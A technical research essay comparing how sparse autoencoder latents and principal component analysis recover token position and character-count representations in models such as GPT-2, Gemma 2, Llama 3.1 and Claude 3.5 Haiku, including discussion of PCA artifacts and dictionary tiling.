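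A pair of latents can represent a value that goes negative, even though activations can't. Suppose the model stores position as a number z along one direction d, running from −1 at the start of the text to 1 at the end. One latent has activation max(0, z) and direction d, and the other has activation max(0, −z) and direction −d. Their contributions always sum to exactly z·d, and at most one is active at a time. The first latent's activation is zero for the first half of the text and then rises, while the second's falls to zero by the middle. The workshop paper *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* reports that the two members of a pair never fire together.

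Dorrell (2026) proves in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* that, for data along a single line, an ideal dictionary with an L1 penalty needs at most two latents, even if some of the data form a distant clump. If more than half of the data sit at the lowest value, one latent suffices. Otherwise the best solution is an antipodal pair, split at roughly the median. Dorrell also cites a finding by Sun and colleagues that the pairs disappear when an SAE can use negative activations, since one latent can then cover both halves of the line.

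The same theory suggests that bumps should appear when the data lie in many directions from the decoder's offset. With a very small penalty, an ideal dictionary needs one latent for each separate direction. A straight line through the offset has only two directions. On a circle around the offset, every position lies in its own direction, so further latents keep reducing the loss, as they did in Michaud and colleagues' simulations. A helix combines the two cases. Position rises steadily along the axis, which a pair of latents could cover, and turns in the other two dimensions, which a row of bumps could cover. However, Dorrell's proof assumes a perfect encoder and an L1 penalty, while the Gemma Scope SAEs use a JumpReLU and a different penalty.

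The pairs also help to explain why Sun and colleagues used projections. A latent's activation is zero on its partner's half of the line and wherever the projection is below the JumpReLU threshold, so it gives no information about position there. The projection varies along the whole line. The reason Sun and colleagues give is their hypothesis that a latent's direction encodes position even when the latent is inactive.

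For the ideal pair above, the choice hardly matters, because each latent's activations would still have a correlation with position of 0.94 in absolute value. It matters more when the threshold is high. If the first latent were active only on the last tenth of the text, the correlation would fall to 0.52, and variation between tokens could easily push it below 0.4. The drawback of projections is that they test a direction in the residual stream and don't show when the latent fires. They also count each direction twice, since the projections of the two latents in a pair are mirror images.

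### Retraining without the dense subspace

To test whether dense latents are a by-product of SAE training, Sun and colleagues trained an SAE on layer 25, the model's last. They then zeroed the activations' components in the subspace spanned by the SAE's dense latents and trained a new SAE on the result, which learned virtually no dense latents. As a control, they did the same with the subspace spanned by an equal number of other latents, and the new SAE still learned many dense ones. The results were the same for dictionaries of about 16,000 and 33,000 latents.

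The dense latents should have come back if training produced them regardless of its input, so the experiment locates their source in the activations. It doesn't show that each latent stands for one thing the model represents. *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* reports that SAEs with different random starting weights find the same dense subspace but divide it into different latents. Sun and colleagues likewise warn that dense latents may span the right subspace without lining up with the model's own directions, and they offer the overlap between sentence and paragraph latents as a possible example.

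The experiment also provides little evidence about position in particular. In the public SAE for layer 25, about 40% of the dense latents have more than a fifth of their encoder row's length in a ten-dimensional subspace with little direct effect on the next token. About 20% of them promote or suppress tokens that start with a particular letter. Sentence and paragraph latents are mostly in the first ten layers, where nobody has repeated the experiment.

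In *Decompose Sparsely Where You Should, Absorb Densely Where You Should Not*, Deng, Jin and colleagues trained SAEs on layer 12, in the middle of the model, with a second path beside the dictionary. This path could pass on 24 dimensions of the activations without a sparsity penalty, and adding it reduced the number of dense latents by up to 84%. Removing what the path carried increased the model's loss 7.5-fold, so the model depends on it, but Deng and colleagues do not say how much of it encodes position.

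### What each search can find

Sun and colleagues found trends, while most of the earlier searches found bumps. Part of the difference comes from the statistics they used. The table compares three of them on four invented tuning curves, ignoring all variation between tokens:

| Tuning curve | Rank correlation | Peak divided by mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises steadily from 0 to 1 | 1.00 | 2.0 | 0.083 |
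| Rises steadily from 0.9 to 1 | 1.00 | 1.05 | 0.0008 |
| 1 in the middle tenth, 0 elsewhere | 0 | 10 | 0.090 |
| 1 in the first tenth, 0 elsewhere | −0.52 | 10 | 0.090 |

The rank correlation is 1 for both rising curves and 0 for the bump in the middle, because the rise on one side cancels the fall on the other. The bump at the start also produces a nonzero correlation, so a correlation beyond 0.4 is not enough to establish that a latent changes steadily.

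Dividing the peak by the mean has the opposite bias. Both bumps pass Bassi and Tomar's requirement that the peak be more than three times the mean, and both steady rises fail it. T-Tech's ranking by variance gives similar scores to a large rise and a bump, and its top latents included both, but it puts the shallow rise last. The position score for GPT-2 is the height of the peak, which is 1 for all four curves.

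*Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) labels a latent positional if its firings have low entropy over positions. This criterion also favours latents that fire in a narrow range of positions. A latent whose firing rate rises steadily from zero has an entropy only 0.28 bits below the maximum, compared with 3.3 bits below for one that fires only in the middle tenth of positions.

The restriction to dense latents matters as much as the correlation. A latent that covers 50 of the 1,024 positions fires on at most 5% of tokens, so Sun and colleagues would have excluded it before computing any correlation. If Gemma 2 2B has a family of narrow latents like the fifty in GPT-2, they could not have found it.

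For broader latents on a circle, the projection onto a latent's direction is a full wave, even though the latent fires only near the crest. If the wave completes one turn over the context and peaks a quarter of the way through, its rank correlation with position is −0.75. The search would classify this latent as a position latent, and it would look like a steady fall even though it is one of a set of bumps. With two or more full turns, the correlation can't exceed 0.375 in magnitude, and the search would miss the whole set. Sun and colleagues illustrate their position latents with coloured passages of text, which are consistent with a steady change but don't rule out a slow wave.

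Another difference is that GPT-2 adds a learned vector for each position, whereas Gemma 2 uses rotary encoding. A comparison of image models suggests that this can affect what an SAE finds. In *How Vision Transformers Represent Position*, Mannes, Maturi and colleagues (2026) studied transformers that divide an image into a 14-by-14 grid of patches. In four models with learned position vectors, they selected latents by the ratio of the activation in their strongest row or column to their mean activation over the grid. They found 18 to 24 latents per model. In the main model, most of them covered one or two adjacent rows or columns, and together they tiled the grid. Setting that model's 20 latents to zero reduced the accuracy of a probe for a patch's exact position from 99.7% to 22.9%, while removing 20 random latents left it at 99.1%.

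Mannes and colleagues report no such latents in the models with rotary encoding. In those models, position enters only through attention, and SAE reconstructions distorted the spatial structure. Song and Zhong found curved position manifolds in Llama 2, which also uses rotary encoding, so Gemma 2 could still have bumps for token position. Bassi and Tomar found Gemma 2 latents with both shapes for bracket depth.

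### Looking for both shapes at once

A study that could find both would have to include every latent in the dictionary and choose a statistic that ignores shape. One option is the share of a latent's variance that position explains:

η² = Σₚ nₚ (f̄ₚ − f̄)² / Σ (f − f̄)²

Here f is the latent's activation on one token, f̄ₚ is its average over the nₚ tokens at position p, and f̄ is its overall average. The second sum runs over all tokens. If activation didn't vary between tokens at the same position, all four curves in the table would score 1. Voita and colleagues used mutual information as a similar measure for neurons that are either on or off, and with it they found both oscillatory neurons and neurons that respond to broad regions of positions.

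Rare latents need more data. A latent that fires on 0.1% of tokens would fire about 5,000 times in Sun and colleagues' 5.1 million tokens, or five times per position, which is too few for a reliable curve. Averaging over blocks of 64 positions would raise this to 320 per block, but would hide the narrowest bumps.

The researchers would sort the latents by shape only after this selection, identifying trends by the rank correlation of the averaged curve and bumps by the prominence of its peaks. They would have to use activations for this sorting, because activations show whether a latent is limited to one range. Projections could then show whether latents with separate ranges lie along a common line or around a curve.

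The texts would also have to separate the different kinds of position. If some texts started in the middle of a document, a token's position in the input would differ from its position in the document. Wrapping the same documents to several line widths would move the newlines but not the paragraph breaks, which would change the responses of latents that track character count but not of those that track paragraphs.

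## What latents and principal components each recover

Researchers find different latents depending on which tuning curves they accept. Comparing latents with principal components is also difficult because few studies measured both on the same activations. The table lists the cases in which researchers looked for position latents. The percentages are shares of the variance among the averages.

| Model | Quantity | Layer | Latents | Components | Test of agreement |
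|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | Token position | Before layer 0 | About 50 for 128 positions | 3 (about 90%) for 1,024 positions | Plot of decoder directions beside position vectors |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | Character count | 1 and 2 | 10 | 6 (95%) | Curve rebuilt from the latents' activations: close match |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | Characters remaining | About a third of the way through | A family, number not given | 2 (92%) | None |
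| Llama 3.1 8B | Character count or characters remaining | 5 | Top 20 by variance | 3 (97.1%) | Curve projected onto the latents' directions: near overlap |
| Gemma 2 9B | Character count or characters remaining | 11 | Top 20 by variance | 4 (97.6%) | Same projection: near overlap |
| GPT-2 | Character count or characters remaining | 6 | Top 20 by variance | 6 (81.7%) | Same projection: visible gaps |
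| Gemma 3 4B | Character count | All 34; clearest curve at 18 and 22 | 142, of which 27 match a neuron's input | 3 (98.2%) at layer 18 | Latents compared with neurons, not with the curve |
| Gemma 2 2B | Distance from the start of the input, paragraph or sentence | Throughout | Dense latents that follow a trend | Not measured | None |

Researchers have rebuilt the curve from the latents' own activations only for Haiku. T-Tech tested the latents' directions but not when they fire. Bhalla and colleagues tried both methods on days of the week and on colours, using three latents for each, and found that projecting onto the latents' directions recovered the shapes more faithfully than adding up the latents' contributions. The near overlap in Llama and Gemma 2 therefore probably overstates how well their latents rebuild the curve.

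GPT-2 small has about 17 latents for every component, while Haiku has fewer than two. The cut-offs for counting latents and components are partly arbitrary but unlikely to explain a tenfold difference. Some of the difference may come from precision. GPT-2's position vectors contain no error before layer 0, so even a latent for a single position describes something real, whereas very narrow latents in Haiku would mostly describe noise.

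### Where the labels come in

Averaging activations by position requires knowing every token's position beforehand. PCA on unlabelled activations finds the directions of greatest variance, which rarely track position. GPT-2 small is a partial exception. Position dominates the most variable direction of its residual stream up to layer 8, so PCA without labels would probably find at least part of the curve there.

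Labels can also be misleading when two of them are correlated. In the text that Gurnee and colleagues rewrapped, high character counts occur only in wide lines, so the averages for high counts also contain information about line width. Neuroscientists have the same problem when a stimulus and an animal's decision are correlated. *Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data* gives an example with two independent factors, each with two values. The factors are uncorrelated in the data if every combination has 10 trials, but their correlation is 0.8 if two combinations have 10 trials and the other two have 100.

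The remedy proposed there gives every combination equal weight. It splits the data into a part for each factor, a part for their interaction, and noise, then searches for directions that recover one part while suppressing the others. This method is hard to apply to line breaking because it needs data for every combination of count and width, and a count of 120 can't occur in a line of width 40. An analyst could restrict the counts to those that occur at every width, or assume a formula for the missing averages.

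Training a sparse dictionary requires no labels, but in all these cases researchers identified position latents by computing tuning curves or correlations, which require labels for each token's position. The only exceptions are the first two character-count latents in Haiku, which researchers found in an attribution graph.

The two methods also give different kinds of coordinates. A principal component varies along the whole line, and a single value can correspond to more than one character count. If the second component falls and then rises again, it can have the same value at 30 and 120 characters, and only the other components distinguish the two counts. A latent responds to a limited range, such as 35 to 55 characters. When it is active, it gives a rough location by itself, but when it is inactive, it excludes only that range.

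### Waves from a random walk

Interpreting the shape of a PCA plot requires more caution than interpreting the number of components. In *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best*, Dyer and Kording (2023) discuss Shinn's *Phantom oscillations in principal component analysis*, which shows that PCA produces oscillating components when signals are smooth and shifted relative to one another, even if nothing in the data oscillates. Dyer and Kording compare PCA to a filter that keeps low frequencies, because slow waves efficiently describe anything that changes gradually.

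An extreme example comes from Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*. A point starts at the origin and takes n steps, each in a fresh random direction. The path has no shape to discover, and its only regularity is that neighbouring points are close together. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein prove that if the number of dimensions is much larger than n, and n is also large, the k-th component at step t is proportional to

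(1/k) cos(πkt/n)

and accounts for a share of the variance equal to

6/(π²k²)

The first component is half a wave and explains 61% of the variance, the second is a full wave and explains 15%, and the third is a wave and a half and explains 7%. Plotting any two components against each other gives a smooth, regular curve. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein simulated a random walk of 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions, and the plots matched the formula closely.

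A random walk has 83% of its variance in the first three principal components and 91% in the first six. Llama has 97.1% in three and Haiku has 95% in six, but these higher figures could still come from the same effect. A random walk is jagged at every scale, and a smoother path puts even more of its variance into the first few components. A high share is evidence that the averages change gradually with position, but many curves have that property.

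Tiling can also produce the waves, because a row of evenly spaced bumps is a set of smooth, shifted signals, the case Shinn studied. If a model contained only ten localized responses and no wave-like code, PCA would still produce waves. Agreement between latents and principal components is therefore good evidence that both describe the same information, but it doesn't establish which description is closer to how the model works.

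### How far PCA alone can turn a curve

T-Tech measured how far the first two components rotate as the character count increases, and the random walk gives a baseline for that measurement. Let x run from 0 at the start of the line to 1 at the end, and plot

(cos πx, r cos 2πx)

where r is the height of the second wave relative to the first. With r = 1, the curve starts at an angle of 45 degrees. It passes through 0 degrees a quarter of the way along and −90 degrees at the middle, and it ends at −225 degrees. For any r, the total turn is

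180° + 2 arctan r

The random walk has r = ½ and turns through 233 degrees. PCA sorts components by variance, so r can't exceed 1 and these two waves can turn through at most 270 degrees. The table compares these angles with those of the models. T-Tech's angle is its average turn per character multiplied by the 149 steps from 0 to 149. The fitted periods come from a straight line fitted to the angles.

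| Curve | Turn per character | Total turn | Fitted period (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two waves, r = ½ (random walk) | 1.56° | 233° | about 183 |
| Two waves, r = 1 | 1.81° | 270° | about 170 |
| GPT-2 | 1.82° | 271° | 177.1 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 1.76° | 262° | 155.1 |
| Qwen3 8B | 1.90° | 283° | 154.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.94° | 289° | 154.7 |

GPT-2's values almost exactly match those the waves would produce, which fits the other signs that its curve is weak. Llama's curve turns 7% further than the limit, and its period is 9% shorter than the shortest the waves can produce.

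However, the limit of 270 degrees applies only to pure cosines. A parabola with equal variance along its two components turns through 284 degrees around its centre, although it isn't a rotation. Its fitted period is about 180, so it doesn't explain a period of 155 either. Some of the rotation in the three stronger models remains unexplained, but it is much too small to support a claim that they count with angles. The nearly steady rise of Llama's third component is still the better evidence for a helix.

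The same caution applies to the close match between Haiku's principal components and fixed waves. PCA would produce this match if the model represented the count with waves, but it would also do so for almost any smooth curve.

### Evidence that does not rely on the plots

Some of the evidence doesn't involve PCA at all, such as the rough sine wave in single entries of GPT-2's position vectors.

The ringing in the similarities between Haiku's averages is also present before PCA. A random walk has no ringing. Once its mean has been subtracted, the dot product between the points at fractions s and t of the way along, with s before t, is proportional to

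1/3 − t + (s² + t²)/2

The similarity falls steadily as t increases. It can become negative for distant points, but it never becomes positive again. The positive bands in Haiku are therefore a property of its averages, and they are consistent with a curve that bends back and forth within a few dimensions.

Shinn's objection also can't explain why Haiku's line breaking changed when Gurnee and colleagues substituted one character count for another, since replacing the full average vectors requires no PCA. But the substitution experiments test whether the model uses these directions, and they would work just as well if the 150 averages lay along a curve of a different shape, as long as the averages remained distinct.

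The attention weights come closer to testing the shape, because curves made of waves allow the fixed shift that a boundary head performs, while most other twisting curves don't. The usual objection applies to Gurnee and colleagues' plot of the shifted curves in three principal components, but not to the cosine similarities between their probes.

Three heads, compared using the same probes, align counts and widths differently. One keeps equal counts and widths aligned, another aligns each count with a larger width, and the third shifts the count the other way. PCA could make all three curves look wavy, but it can't explain why the shifts differ, because only the heads' weights changed.

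Shabalin and Piotrowski applied the same PCA across layers of Gemma 3 4B and found a smooth spiral at only some of them, so something in the model must change with depth. The change could simply be that neighbouring counts become easier to tell apart, which would alter the relative heights of the waves without the model adopting a spiral as such.

### Does the dictionary create the ranges?

Sparse dictionaries can impose a shape too, as SAEs did when Michaud and colleagues trained them on a plain circle. Localized tuning curves are therefore weak evidence that a model itself divides position into ranges.

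Dictionary size offers a partial test. Michaud and colleagues model an SAE as a budget of N latents to be divided among the features in the data. The frequency of the i-th most common feature is proportional to

i^−(1+α)

and n latents reduce the error on a feature in proportion to

n^−β

If β is smaller than α, splitting common curves ever more finely reduces the loss more than learning rare features does. The number of features the SAE discovers then grows only as

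N^((1+β)/(1+α))

For example, with α = 0.5 and β = 0.1, a dictionary ten times larger would discover about 5.4 times as many features. The other new latents would subdivide curves that smaller dictionaries had already covered.

Haiku's character count doesn't fit that pattern, since three dictionary sizes gave nearly the same ranges. This is good evidence that the ranges don't simply narrow as more latents become available. It doesn't rule out that sparsity creates the ranges, because all three dictionaries were designed to be sparse.

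Michaud and colleagues suggest another check, which needs no labels. If a dictionary places many latents along a low-dimensional curve, neighbouring decoder directions should have cosine similarities close to 1. On a circle, nearest neighbours have a similarity of 0.71 with eight latents and 0.97 with 24. Michaud and colleagues computed nearest-neighbour similarities for SAEs trained on language and vision models and found some differences, but could not determine whether real dictionaries split curves among too many latents.

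The position neurons in OPT and Gemma 3 4B are evidence, independent of any dictionary, that models can form position ranges on their own. But most of Gemma's position latents don't match any of these neurons, and nobody has published this comparison for Haiku.

Bhalla and colleagues compared several SAE designs trained on the same layer of Llama 3.1 8B, using a method that finds the best overall match between two sets of latents. The decoder directions matched poorly, and so did the activations on random text. But the activations matched well when the comparison covered only points along one particular curve. Different dictionaries thus seem to use different latents to preserve the same order and distances along a curve.

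### Capture, shattering and dilution

Bhalla and colleagues also give terms for how completely a dictionary recovers a curve. They treat each activation vector as a sum of points on several curves or surfaces, one for each concept present. The subspace containing one of these curves has k dimensions. For a circle, k is 2.

A dictionary captures the curve if a fixed group of at most k latents can rebuild every point on it to within a small error. The same latents are active everywhere, and their activations serve as coordinates. For a circle, an offset can keep both activations from going negative:

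(cos θ, sin θ) = (−1, −1) + (1 + cos θ)·(1, 0) + (1 + sin θ)·(0, 1)

The first term is the offset. The two latents have activations 1 + cos θ and 1 + sin θ, which are both positive almost everywhere.

Tiling requires more than k latents. Bhalla and colleagues distinguish two forms of it. In shattering, the latents divide the curve into regions with little overlap, and only one or a few fire at any point. In dilution, several partly redundant latents fire at each point, and the active group changes gradually along the curve.

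The circle also helps explain why capture is rare. The two capturing latents have an average combined activation of 2, compared with 1.27 for four latents that point in perpendicular and opposite directions, so an L1 penalty favours the four. Sparsity penalties also discourage latents that capture position, because every token has a position and these latents would fire on nearly every token.

Bhalla and colleagues prove that capture is possible when a group of k decoder directions spans the right subspace, reconstruction is accurate, and every pair of decoder directions in the dictionary has an absolute cosine similarity below 1/(2k − 1). The proof assumes an ideal procedure for choosing the active latents instead of a trained encoder. For Haiku's six dimensions, the limit is 1/11, or 0.09. Any ten directions within six dimensions must include a pair with an absolute similarity of at least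 0.27, so the guarantee doesn't apply to Haiku's ten decoder directions if they lie mostly in the character count subspace.

Bhalla and colleagues built artificial data from 48 known shapes, including circles, helices and spheres, to see when each form occurs. Each sample contained four shapes. They trained TopK SAEs with 512 latents and varied how many could be active at once. The SAEs captured the shapes best with about four active latents. Unrelated shapes shared latents when fewer were active, and redundant latents fired on the same points when many more were active.

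They then trained five types of SAE on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B, with 64 to 256 latents active at once for most types. For each curve, they added latents one at a time, each time choosing the one that explained the most remaining variance, and measured how well the latents' own activations rebuilt the curve. The explained variance kept rising well beyond k latents before levelling off. Bhalla and colleagues conclude that current SAEs are mostly in the dilution regime.

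The nine examples tested include colours, temperatures, ages and years, but not character count or token position. The closest to position is sentence length, measured at the end of 5,000 sentences from Wikipedia. The latents for sentence length had mixed responses instead of one clear range each.

### Placing the position latents in the scheme

The formal definitions depend on which latents fire together. Let sᵢ be 1 when latent i is active and −1 when it is not. Bhalla and colleagues fit an Ising model, originally a model of magnets, to these values:

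p(s) ∝ exp(Σ Jᵢⱼ sᵢ sⱼ + Σ hᵢ sᵢ)

The number hᵢ accounts for how often latent i fires. Controlling for all the other latents, the coupling Jᵢⱼ is positive if two latents tend to fire together and negative if they tend to exclude each other. The signed cohesion of a group, ρ, is the average sign of its couplings. It is close to 1 in capture, close to −1 in shattering, and between the two in dilution. Both forms of tiling also require a group much larger than k.

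Nobody has fitted this model to position latents, but the published tuning curves allow a rough guess. Haiku's ten latents form 45 pairs. If only the nine pairs of immediate neighbours had positive couplings, ρ would be (9 − 36)/45, or −0.6. If latents two places apart also fired together often enough to have positive couplings, 17 pairs would be positive and ρ would be −0.24. With a threshold of 0.5, the first result would count as shattering and the second as dilution. Haiku also has only ten latents for six dimensions, so it fits neither category well.

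GPT-2 small is a clearer case of shattering. It has about 50 latents for a curve that lies mostly in three dimensions, and each latent covers a short stretch of the curve. If only neighbours fired together, ρ would be −0.92. The start of the text is an exception because some early positions have several latents each.

The steady latents in Gemma 2 2B come closest to capture in number, because an antipodal pair uses two latents for a straight line and capture would need one. But the paired latents never fire together, so their ρ would be −1, the opposite of what capture requires. The definitions have no category for such a small group of mutually exclusive latents.

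We can't yet classify Llama and Gemma 2 9B. T-Tech's top 20 latents outnumber the dimensions of the curve, but T-Tech chose that number. T-Tech also reports only average activations, without saying which latents fire on the same tokens.

### Finding the groups without labels

The couplings can also be used to group latents without knowing what they represent. Bhalla and colleagues compared five measures of how closely two latents are related, using three latents each for colours, days and temperature. Ising couplings and the probability that one latent fires when another does separated the three groups best. Similarity between decoder directions failed to separate them. Latents for distant parts of a curve can point in quite different directions, and latents that capture a curve may be nearly perpendicular.

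In their full procedure, Bhalla and colleagues fit the couplings, divide the latents into communities with strong links of either sign, and check whether each community's activations lie in a few dimensions. On a TopK-style SAE with about 33,000 latents, they recovered temperature, colours and political bias. They also found a group they had not been looking for, which tracks the degree of measurement error in scientific text. They still call the approach unreliable, because latents that respond to several things obscure which latents fire together.

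Character count would be a demanding but useful test. Its latents should form a chain, with positive couplings between neighbours and negative ones between latents further apart. Following the chain would order the latents without labels, and the sequence in which they fire on successive tokens would show which end is the start of the line. A researcher could then check this order against the true counts, which is impossible for a concept like scientific uncertainty.

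The number of possible pairs makes the search difficult. A dictionary of 33,000 latents has more than 500 million pairs, and Haiku's crosscoder, with 10 million latents, has about 50 trillion. Someone would have to narrow the search first, for example to latents that fire often in wrapped text.

*Boundary Detection for High-Dimensional Point Clouds* makes partial progress with a geometric approach, but it still relies on labels because it computes its surface from averages for each combination of count and width.
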